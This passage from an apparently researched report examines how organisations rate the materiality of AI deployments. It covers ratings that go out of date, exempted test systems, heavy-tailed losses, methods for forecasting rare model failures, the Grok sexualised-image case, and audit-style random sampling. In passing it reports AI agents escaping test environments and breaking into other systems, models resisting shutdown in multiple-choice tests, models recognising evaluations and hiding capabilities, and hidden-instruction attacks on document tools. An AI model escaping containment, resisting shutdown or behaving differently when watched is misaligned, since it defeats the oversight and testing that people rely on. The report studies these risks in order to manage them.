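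Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised, so the low scores do not prove that the companies misjudge their models. But when a policy lacks clear thresholds, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a given rating was a mistake.

### Ratings that go out of date

An AI system's rating can become wrong without anyone changing the form. Suppose staff correctly rate a meeting summariser low in January. In March the supplier replaces the model with one that more readily follows instructions hidden in documents. In May an administrator lets the summariser read email and send invitations. By September, managers are using its summaries to write performance reviews, so an invented remark could affect someone's pay. The inventory entry, "summarises meetings", is still accurate but includes none of these changes.

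Suppliers make this harder to track. ASIFMA, the securities industry association, told Singapore's regulator that its members were concerned about frequent, unannounced changes to third-party AI products. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. Stelling and colleagues point out that people may discover new ways to attack it or build software around it that lets it do more.

New users or a new setting can be enough to change a system's risk rating. appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that predicts when machines need maintenance, which may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine because it is part of critical infrastructure. A program that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may also be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it starts to take account of employees' personal characteristics. The institute advises startups to repeat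 the classification throughout a product's life.

Even a low rate of change can make accurate ratings out of date. If 2% of the example fleet's 400 low-rated deployments change enough in a year to deserve a high rating, eight will be under-rated by December, even if every rating was correct in January. The earlier calculations gave the same number, but there the errors were in the original ratings.

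### Systems that nobody rates

Some AI never gets a rating because the rules leave it out. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes or scientific research, and it generally exempts testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Canada's rules cover systems in production but not those in test environments. The US memorandum lets agencies run limited pilots without the full set of safeguards for high-impact AI.

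These exemptions are sensible because developers could hardly test anything if each experiment needed the approval required for a finished product. But they assume that a system under test cannot affect the outside world. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. An internal test run may involve a new model, few safeguards and access to powerful tools, so it can be more material than the product customers eventually get. Some rules have started to reflect this. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they manage risk in their internal deployments too.

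Older systems can be exempt as well. Under the amended AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. It is less clear what happens if the design stays the same but people start using the system for something more important. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

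### The complaint that ratings are too high

Industry groups tend to worry about the opposite error. ASIFMA argued that Singapore's draft guidelines could impose full AI governance on low-impact internal tools, such as software that detects anomalies in data. It objected especially to the use of complexity as one of the three main dimensions of the rating, arguing that a simple model can matter far more to customers than a complex internal tool. Complexity also does little to distinguish between AI agents if they all count as complex.

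ASIFMA is right that complexity is a poor measure of how much harm a failure would do, though it can still be a reason to test. The startup study also gives some support to the general complaint about over-rating, since the AI raters labelled 49 of the 270 low-risk startups (18%) high-risk. The same rate among 400 low-rated deployments would produce about 73 false alarms, more than the 60 full evaluations the organisation can do in a year.

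However, some of ASIFMA's remedies would make under-rating harder to detect. It proposed that institutions record only a minimal set of facts about low-risk AI and not be required to document how they selected it. Shorter records would save work on hundreds of harmless systems. But if the record leaves out which tools a system can operate, what data it can read and how many people use it, nobody can tell from the inventory that a low rating is no longer accurate. Recording those three facts need not add much to the owner's paperwork if software collects them.

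## How much of the total harm can sit among low-rated deployments?

If every rating in the example fleet is right, the low tier accounts for 12.5% of the fleet's expected loss. The 20 high-rated deployments have an expected loss of 100 each, the 80 medium ones 10 each and the 400 low ones 1 each, so the low tier's share is 400 out of 3,200. That share can be much larger if the ratings understate the danger of a few low-rated deployments by a lot, or of a great many by a little. Low-rated deployments that depend on the same model can also fail together, which makes a very large loss more likely even if the expected loss stays the same.

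### A few large errors or many small ones

If eight of the 400 low-rated deployments are truly high, as assumed earlier, the low tier's share of total harm rises to 30%. With 25 truly high deployments, about 6% of the tier, the share would exceed half. A single truly high deployment could also push it past half, because the high tier has no upper limit on harm.

Suppose instead that the risk staff have underestimated every low-rated deployment by a factor of three. Each has an expected loss of 3, still far below the medium figure of 10, so no individual rating is wrong. Yet the tier's total is almost the same as with eight hidden deployments.

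| What is true of the 400 low-rated deployments | Low tier's expected loss | Share of the fleet's total |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings and estimates are right | 400 | 12.5% |
| Eight are truly high | 1,192 | 30% |
| Each is three times as risky as estimated | 1,200 | 30% |
| 25 are truly high | 2,875 | 51% |
| One has an expected loss of 3,000 | 3,399 | 55% |

Auditors take precautions against small errors that add up. If an error of €1 million would matter to readers of the accounts, two undetected errors of €600,000 would together matter as well. International auditing standards therefore require auditors to plan their tests around a lower threshold, called performance materiality, which firms commonly set at 50% to 75% of overall materiality, the threshold for the accounts as a whole. Auditors also list the errors they find, leaving out only the clearly trivial ones, and compare the total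 with overall materiality.

An organisation could set its tier boundaries in a similar way. If it rates a deployment low whenever the expected loss is below 5, the low tier's total expected loss could be nearly 2,000, as much as the high tier's, even if every rating is correct. If it can tolerate a total of only 800 from the low tier, the boundary should be 2. It could also keep one list of minor complaints about all its low-rated tools, since 40 teams that each report one bad translation may not know about the other 39 reports.

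Small, widespread errors are much easier to discover than a few large ones. If every low-rated deployment is three times as risky as estimated, evaluators will notice in almost any deployment they evaluate. The 13 random evaluations in the original allocation would probably be enough to detect that kind of error, but they have a 77% chance of missing all eight hidden deployments.

### When low-rated deployments fail together

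Suppose that 300 of the 400 low-rated deployments use the same rented model, and that each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs 100. If the failures are independent, the organisation can expect about three a year, and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in a thousand. But if every failure comes from the same fault in the model, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 300 deployments fail, at a cost of 30,000.

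The expected loss is 300 a year in both cases, so they look the same in a list of individual ratings. But even if the shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each deployment's risk, the organisation has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing 30,000. If failures are independent, the loss at about the same odds is 1,000.

Such a fault could arise when a supplier's update makes the model more willing to follow instructions hidden in documents. Every summariser and search tool built on the model would become vulnerable on the same day. The organisation should therefore rate the model as well as its uses, and base the model's rating on the combined materiality of all its uses. In this example, the model's expected loss is 300, three times that of a typical high-rated deployment, although each of its uses is rated low.

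Evaluating a shared model once covers part of the risk in all 300 deployments, so it is an unusually efficient use of evaluation effort. If high-rated deployments use the same model, their full evaluations already test some of its weaknesses. But an organisation may run its low-rated tools on a cheaper model that none of the high-rated ones use, so nobody may have tested that model in depth.

### Why past losses are a poor guide

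Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still account for much of the total. Suppose that, of 10,000 AI incidents, 9,000 cost €1,000 each, 900 cost €10,000, 90 cost €100,000, nine cost €1 million and one costs €10 million. The total is €46 million, an average of €4,600 per incident. The 1% of incidents that cost €100,000 or more account for 61% of the total.

An organisation that has had 20 such incidents has an 82% chance of having had none that cost €100,000 or more. If it has had none, its average cost per incident will be about €1,800, well under half the true figure. The other 18% of organisations will get an average that is too high, sometimes far too high. The averages balance out across all organisations, but most organisations will underestimate the risk if they rely on their own records.

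Few records exist in any case. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note how little data there is on harm that AI has actually caused, and they build their estimates from separate parts:

risk = how often a chain of events starts × chance that it runs to the end × harm if it does

Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible losses, which shows, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

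The ranges matter because multiplying three best guesses can underestimate the expected loss. Suppose each part is equally likely to be three times its best guess or a third of it. Each part then averages 1.67 times its best guess and, if the errors are independent, the expected loss is 1.67³, or about 4.6, times the product of the best guesses. The estimates still depend on expert judgement, and the method takes too much work to use on 400 small tools. It would be more practical for a model that many of them share.

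### Rare failures in widely used systems

For a single deployment, the calculation can be simpler:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure

Suppose 50 employees each use an assistant 20 times a day, 250 days a year, and one answer in 100,000 is harmful. They will get two or three harmful answers a year. If 5,000 employees start using it, the number rises to 250, although the model and its description in the inventory are the same. A test of 3,000 runs would have only a 3% chance of producing a harmful answer.

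Public chatbots have far more users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate will produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

Training and filters often make bad behaviour rare without removing it. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, which developers then make improbable. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. For a second model, the figures were 1.6% and 64%. The two models would therefore look equally safe in a test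 with one answer per request.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, which organisations that rent a model rarely have. Small changes in the wording of a request could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

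### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. The method starts with the chance that each test question will elicit the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous question every time in a test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of answering it.

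The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten questions with the highest scores. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed a given score tends to fall along a straight line:

log(share of questions above the score) = *a* × score + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the top ten scores and extend the line. A test of 1,000 questions gives points down to about one question in 1,000, and the extended line predicts the score that one question in 100,000 would exceed. Converting this score back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest question of 100,000 in deployment.

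Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

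In another experiment, which resembles a fleet of deployments that share a model, the researchers had a language model generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular use, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most useful for questions where no prompt in the test set had made the model prefer the misaligned option, and on those the error was 0.14. Real deployments also differ in their tools and data, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

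The method assumes that test questions come from the same source as those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. They suggest that the scores may have a heavier tail than the straight line allows, or that real use may include a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.

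Jones and colleagues generated each set of requests from a single instruction, so the requests were probably more alike than those of real users, which may explain the better results. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, the method reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60, but only someone who can retrain the model can use it.

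OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct method. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. It used about 1.3 million conversations to study 20 kinds of bad behaviour across several models. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Models are also less likely to recognise realistic conversations as tests. This matters because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide dangerous capabilities. One OpenAI model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones, but it classified almost all of the material in some traditional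 evaluations as tests.

An organisation could replay its own logs in this way before it accepts a new version of a shared model. However, OpenAI cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times. Red-teaming can uncover rarer failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for extreme failures does not show how likely they are.

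### Grok's image editing

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In the summer of 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates images and video and has a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. On 14 August, a group of advocacy organisations asked regulators to investigate it (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025). One of the signatories, EPIC (2025), said that Spicy mode was not available for uploaded photos, but that the tool could still produce nude images resembling real people.

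X's safety teams had also repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three members.

The formal risk assessments contained little of this. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Mondaq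 reports that investigators in Canada found that the company did not finish its privacy assessment of Grok Imagine until March 2026, and that the assessment "did not accurately reflect" the risks.

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people, including by removing their clothes (Newswav gives the dates). Over the next 11 days, Grok produced about 4.6 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children implies only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it wrong by about 20%. AI also did some of the classification, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of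 sexualized images*. Still, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a separate estimate of a similar order of magnitude, at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

Grok's account posted in early January that there had been "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still allowed it. By then, several countries, including France, Britain and India, had begun investigations, according to TechSpot. X said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible.

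Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026)). The commissioner recommended suspending the function until there were better safeguards, but cannot compel compliance. The companies disputed the findings (JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026)), though the commissioner's office says they committed to further measures, including better procedures for anticipating privacy problems. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit deepfakes on the platform. The European Commission's investigation was still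 open in December.

About 65% of the images were sexualised, so an afternoon spent testing the requests that users later made would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The safety teams' warnings also suggest that ignorance was not the main reason for the weak safeguards. The case is better evidence of how quickly harm can grow when a company leaves a widely used system out of its risk assessment and then adds a dangerous function.

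### The case against planning for the worst

Grok had millions of users, while most of the 400 low-rated deployments in the example fleet are small tools, each used by a single team. If a team uses a translation aid 1,000 times a year and it fails seriously once in a million uses, the team can expect one serious failure every thousand years. Jones and colleagues note that searching for bad behaviour can turn up examples too rare to occur in practice. A determined red team could probably make most translation aids produce something alarming, but that alone would be a poor reason to give them a high materiality rating.

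If the organisation assumed that any low-rated deployment might actually be high-materiality and planned for a loss of 100 from each, the low tier would account for 40,000 of the 42,800 total, or 93%. The organisation would then have little reason to treat a loan system differently from a meeting summariser, so the ratings would no longer help it divide its 60 evaluations.

The low tier's 30% share of the harm is less alarming because it is spread across 400 deployments. With eight truly high deployments among them, a low-rated deployment picked at random has an expected loss of about 3, compared with 10 for a medium one. Evaluating it therefore covers less than a third as much expected harm. About 37 of the 400 would have to be truly high for the expected losses to be equal.

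This is a strong argument against spreading full evaluations evenly across hundreds of small tools. It is a weaker argument against checking a model that 300 of them share, because one evaluation can address a much larger risk. Expected loss is also the same for 300 separate losses of 100 as for a single loss of 30,000, although the single loss might ruin an organisation that could survive the separate ones.

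An organisation can also limit the worst case without testing for it. A summariser that cannot send email, read customer records or serve more than one team can do much less damage. Such restrictions make a low rating more like the recorded value of a ledger entry, which limits how much the entry can be overstated.

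## How much testing should low-rated deployments get?

Such restrictions limit the harm only if they are in place, so somebody has to check that they are. The organisation in the example therefore has to decide on a minimum amount of testing for the low tier, and whether to use full evaluations or screens that take less effort.

### Why test something that looks safe?

Short of testing the whole tier, random checks are the only unbiased way to measure how often low ratings are wrong. If staff test a random sample of deployments, the share they find under-rated will on average match the share in the whole tier. If they test only the deployments that look suspicious, the result depends on how accurate their suspicions are. Some deployments can have a higher chance of being drawn than others, as long as every deployment has some chance and the organisation knows each one's chance and weights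 the results accordingly.

International auditing standards contain two rules of this kind. The first, like the European Court of Auditors' rule, requires auditors to test the figures directly for every material type of transaction or balance, however low they rate the risk. This protects against misjudging how likely an error is. It gives less protection when auditors underestimate an item's importance, because it applies only to items they already consider material.

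Under the second rule, auditors must make some of their work unpredictable in its nature, timing or extent, because managers who know which accounts an auditor always skips can hide fraud in them. The standards suggest arriving unannounced or testing accounts that would normally be too small or too safe to examine.

The most obvious fact to hide about an AI deployment is one that would raise its rating. Suppose an owner can avoid three weeks of paperwork by leaving a risky permission out of the description. With 13 random full evaluations a year among 400 deployments, the owner has about a 3% chance of being checked in a given year. A purely selfish owner would gain from the omission unless the penalty for discovery exceeded about 92 weeks of work. A small minimum number of full evaluations is therefore a weak deterrent, and no threat prevents honest mistakes, which are probably more common.

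A fixed rotation would be even weaker, because a team tested in March would know that evaluators wouldn't return for years. A new random draw each year could pick any team, including those just tested.

### Random checks on workplaces with few injuries

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already uses a floor like this. Its directive *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), which covers non-construction workplaces with at least 20 employees, directs inspectors mainly to those that report high or rising injury rates. Inspectors also visit a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to verify their reports, and a random sample of those that did not report, so that employers can't escape inspection by withholding their figures.

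To find AI tools that staff never registered, an organisation could use the same method as the sample of non-reporters. It could pick tools at random from its purchasing records or network logs and check whether each is in the inventory.

OSHA's local offices have little opportunity to influence the selection. Software picks workplaces at random in batches of 5 to 50, and with limited exceptions an office must open an inspection at every workplace in one batch before starting the next. Without this rule, a busy office might skip the sites that looked least promising, and the sample would no longer be random.

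The programme led to 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024. Inspectors found more violations per visit than in OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction, though about the same number of serious ones. These figures combine workplaces with high and low injury rates, so they do not show how often a low rate was misleading.

There is good reason to expect that a low rating is sometimes wrong. According to *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a blog post from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules. It also misses dangerous firms whose rates are low, either because they report inaccurately or because their hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. An AI deployment with a dangerous permission that nobody has yet exploited is much like the second kind of firm.

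### The evidence for targeting

Every random check takes time that inspectors could have spent on a more likely offender. Blanc and Faure (*Smart Enforcement*, 2018) report the argument that inspectors should choose whom to inspect by risk rather than at random. Two studies of real inspections support targeting quite strongly.

In the first study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at these plants rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

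The researchers then used the results to build a model of how the regulator picks its targets. About half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, but even poor information can be much better than none when a few plants are far worse than the rest.

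The second study used an OSHA programme that assigned some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (9%) over the next five years. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

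Targeting the highest risk can lead a regulator to a different company than targeting the largest reduction in risk. In *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, Black and Baldwin (2010) imagine two companies, Millco, which presents 80 units of risk, and Scatterco, which presents 90. Millco has one site and cooperative managers, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces its risk to 20 units. Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, so the same £5,000 reduces its risk only to 70. A regulator that targeted the highest risk would choose Scatterco and reduce risk by 20 units instead of 60.

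The difference was small in OSHA's case, but it could be larger for AI. Making a loan system treat applicants fairly may take months, whereas an administrator can remove an unnecessary email permission from a summariser in minutes. Some dangers in the low tier may be unusually quick to fix once somebody finds them.

The studies are strong evidence against assigning all inspections at random. They also support keeping some random ones, because without them the researchers would have had no fair comparison for judging the targeting. The Indian regulator and OSHA had gathered years of evidence from plants and workplaces, whereas the organisation in the example may know nothing about most of its low-rated deployments beyond what their owners wrote.

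### Lighter checks in clinical trials

Clinical trial sponsors send monitors to participating hospitals to check consent forms and compare reported data with patients' records. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues tested whether monitors could do fewer of these checks where the risk was lower. Their experiment, ADAMON, covered 213 sites in 11 trials. Within each trial, they randomly assigned sites to extensive or lighter monitoring.

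At the extensively monitored sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient. Under lighter monitoring, they checked consent forms and confirmed that patients existed, but examined other key data for only a sample of patients. The sample was usually at least 20%, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems. In the three trials rated low-risk, each lightly monitored site received about one visit instead of five. Across all 11 trials, extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as lighter monitoring.

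Independent auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored checked the records of 1,618 patients for major problems in five areas, including consent, treatment and the reporting of serious side effects. They found at least one major problem for 996 patients (62%). The share was 64% with extensive monitoring and 59% with lighter monitoring. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, the researchers found that the level of monitoring had almost no effect. At most, extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with major problems by about eight percentage points.

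This is good evidence that an organisation can check low-risk work much less without making it noticeably worse. But the lighter monitoring still included a visit to every low-risk site, so ADAMON supports a low minimum of checking and gives no evidence for having no minimum. It also excluded high-risk trials, because the two approaches would have been almost the same for them.

The high rate of problems in both groups suggests that the extra checks also achieved so little because they did not remove the causes. Many problems came from complicated or ambiguous trial rules, which more checking could not fix. In some trials, staff also responded weakly to what monitors found. An organisation that does not act on its evaluation results would likewise gain little from doubling the number of evaluations.

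The results were less reassuring for serious side effects that hospitals reported late or not at all. Of these, 18% went unreported under extensive monitoring (23 events among 755 audited patients) and 31% under lighter monitoring (50 among 863). The hospitals and trials differed, so some of the gap may be chance, but Brosteanu and colleagues regard it as some evidence that monitors get missing reports filed.

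A Swiss hospital later applied ADAMON's risk ratings to its own research. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 2,961 problems that monitors there had recorded in 43 studies. Studies rated high-risk tended to have fewer problems. The researchers concluded that the rating gave too little weight to the factors that made problems more likely.

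The pattern, judged by eye from charts, does not necessarily mean that the ratings were wrong. The ratings partly reflected how dangerous a treatment was, but about 95% of the recorded problems were administrative or concerned patients' rights, such as a wrongly dated consent form, and only 1% concerned patient safety. A dangerous trial may have very careful paperwork. Similarly, a highly material AI deployment can have fewer faults than a trivial one, so counting faults in each tier is a poor test of materiality ratings. Evaluators testing low-tier deployments should record how much harm each one could do as well as what is wrong with it.

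### Low risk by nature or by good management

Random selection treats all 400 low-rated deployments alike, but they may be rated low for different reasons. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied how four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland deal with low-risk sites such as septic tanks and dry cleaners. The regulators mostly used the same methods as at high-risk sites, but less often or less intensively. Black and Baldwin suggest distinguishing sites whose risk is inherently low from those whose net risk is low because of good management, much as Singapore's draft separated inherent from residual materiality. They also distinguish stable risks from those that may change or add up across many sites.

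A translation aid with no access to other systems is inherently low-risk. An assistant that prepares customer refunds has a low net risk only if a clerk actually checks each refund, so it should get more of the minimum testing reserved for low-rated deployments. If 100 of the 400 low-rated deployments are like the refund assistant, the organisation could screen a random half of them and a random tenth of the others, for a total of 80 screens. Because every deployment has a known chance of selection, the results still give an unbiased estimate for the tier if each result in the first group counts for two deployments and each in the second counts for ten.

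Black and Baldwin also consider who runs the site. Their grid combines the four types of low risk with four types of firm, classified by how willing and able they are to comply. They recommend light regulation for willing and capable firms in all four risk types. They reserve the most intensive regulation for less willing firms, mainly where the risk may change. An organisation could similarly check more often on a team that has previously failed to register new permissions. The grid is based on research and discussions with regulators rather than a trial of its effect on pollution, so its effectiveness is unproven.

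Black and Baldwin list 22 methods for low-risk sites, many of which need few inspectors. Random inspections take little effort to plan, and Black and Baldwin think publicity can make them an effective deterrent. A regulator can sample a river downstream instead of visiting every farm beside it, and an organisation can similarly sample the emails its AI tools send. Regulators can also rely on inspections by others. England's Environment Agency cut its inspections of certain pig and poultry farms from twice a year to once every three years because private assurance companies inspected them annually and shared the results.

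Black and Baldwin also observe that a regulator may rate only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to manage. If the organisation in the example did this, some deployments are in the low tier because its budget ran out, and its staff could probably identify which ones.

### Catching and measuring at the same time

An organisation can keep random checks separate from targeted ones or combine them in a single draw. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps them separate. It selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for an almost line-by-line audit, and chooses others because they look likely to yield unpaid tax. It uses the random audits to estimate total unpaid tax and to provide the data for a risk score that helps select the other audits. A floor of random checks can therefore measure how accurate targeting is now and make it more accurate later.

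Random audits also burden the people audited. In the simulations by Henderson and colleagues, 53% of randomly selected returns led to no significant change, compared with 37% of those with the highest predicted underpayment. Honest taxpayers may see such an audit as unfair, and the researchers cite evidence that it can make them less compliant later. In a low tier where 98% of deployments deserve their rating, nearly every team given a random full evaluation will have done nothing wrong.

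The researchers' mixed method, which recovered almost as much tax as pure targeting, works as follows:

1. A model predicts the underpayment on every return, and the agency can audit a set number of the highest predictions outright.
2. A formula converts the remaining predictions into scores. One setting controls how steeply the scores rise with the prediction, and therefore how strongly the method favors likely offenders.
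3. The method groups returns with similar scores and picks groups at random, with a better chance for those with higher average scores. It then picks a return at random within the chosen group.
4. Each audited return counts in the estimate in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

The agency can also build a floor into the draw by setting a minimum chance of selection for every group. Without it, a return from a rarely picked group could get an enormous weight, as happened when one hidden deployment had to represent 31.

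A version that gave up some revenue for precision recovered $40.5 million, compared with the earlier version's $41.5 million, and reduced the standard deviation of its estimates from 31% to 24.5%. The simplest alternative, choosing a tenth of the audits at random and the rest by predicted underpayment, recovered $41.3 million. That was about 5% less than pure targeting, a difference within the margin of error. An estimate based on the random tenth alone had a standard deviation of 37%, so the combined draw made better use of the same number of audits.

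A 10% floor therefore sacrificed little in the IRS simulation, which had 600 audits a year and in which nearly half of all returns chosen at random led to a significant change. In the example fleet, the same floor would provide six full evaluations, with only about an 11% chance of finding at least one of eight hidden deployments. With 60 evaluations and an error rate of 2%, the organisation needs a less intensive check that it can apply to many more deployments.

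### When a screen beats a full evaluation

Screens are sometimes wrong, so each deployment a screen flags still needs a full evaluation to check whether it is under-rated. Let a full evaluation take 1 unit of effort and a screen take *c* units. Let *p* be the share of deployments that are under-rated, *h* the share of those that the screen flags (its hit rate) and *f* the share of correctly rated deployments that it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). Assume for now that a full evaluation never misses a danger.

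The average cost of screening one deployment, including any follow-up, is

*c* + *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the screen finds an under-rated deployment with probability *ph*. A random full evaluation finds one with probability *p* and costs 1. Screening finds more for the same money if

*ph* ÷ (*c* + *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*) > *p*

Dividing both sides by *p* and multiplying out gives *h* > *c* + *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Moving the *ph* to the left leaves (1 − *p*)*h* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and therefore

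*h* − *f* > *c* ÷ (1 − *p*)

When few deployments are under-rated, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the hit rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate by slightly more than the relative cost of the screen.

Suppose a screen in the example fleet takes a tenth as much effort as a full evaluation, catches 70% of under-rated deployments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With eight under-rated deployments among the 400, *p* is 2%. The difference between the two rates is 65 percentage points, well above the threshold of 0.1 ÷ 0.98, or 10.2 points, so screening is clearly the better option.

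Screening 200 randomly chosen deployments takes 20 units. On average, four of the 200 are under-rated, and the screen flags 2.8 of them along with 9.8 of the other 196. The 12.6 follow-ups bring the total to 32.6 units. Using 32.6 units for random full evaluations instead would find an average of only 0.65 under-rated deployments. The chance of finding at least one is about 97% with screening and 50% with random full evaluations.

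A screen that is worse or takes more effort quickly loses much of this advantage. The table shows the average number found for 32.6 units in each case.

| Method | Relative cost | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Under-rated deployments found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen in the example | 0.1 | 70% | 5% | 2.8 |
| Screen that misses more | 0.1 | 30% | 5% | 1.3 |
| Screen that costs more | 0.3 | 70% | 5% | 1.3 |
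| Screen with many false alarms | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | 1.1 |
| Screen that barely works | 0.1 | 15% | 5% | 0.64 |
| Random full evaluations | none | none | none | 0.65 |

False alarms matter because almost all the deployments are correctly rated. Even in the best case, about three quarters of follow-ups are at harmless deployments. The hospital risk score, which flagged 48% of poor trusts and 52% of good ones, would fail the rule even if it cost nothing.

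An AI screen could fail too if it relied on the owner's description, as the rating did. A useful screen has to draw on other evidence, for example by reading the tool's actual permissions from the software, counting its users, or testing how it responds to a document with hidden instructions.

Running 200 screens would leave only about seven evaluations for the 80 medium-rated deployments after the organisation had evaluated its 20 high-rated ones. The organisation could instead use the 13 units originally allocated to the low tier for 80 random screens and about five follow-ups, without taking anything from the medium tier. These would find an average of 1.1 under-rated deployments, compared with 0.26 for 13 full evaluations, and raise the chance of finding at least one from 23% to about 70%.

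Screens are also a better deterrent because they reach more teams. With 80 random screens and a 70% hit rate, an owner who leaves out a risky permission has a 14% chance of being discovered. If the omission saves three weeks of paperwork, it stops being worthwhile when discovery would set the owner back more than about 21 weeks, instead of 92. With 200 screens, this threshold falls below nine weeks.

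### How good is the screen?

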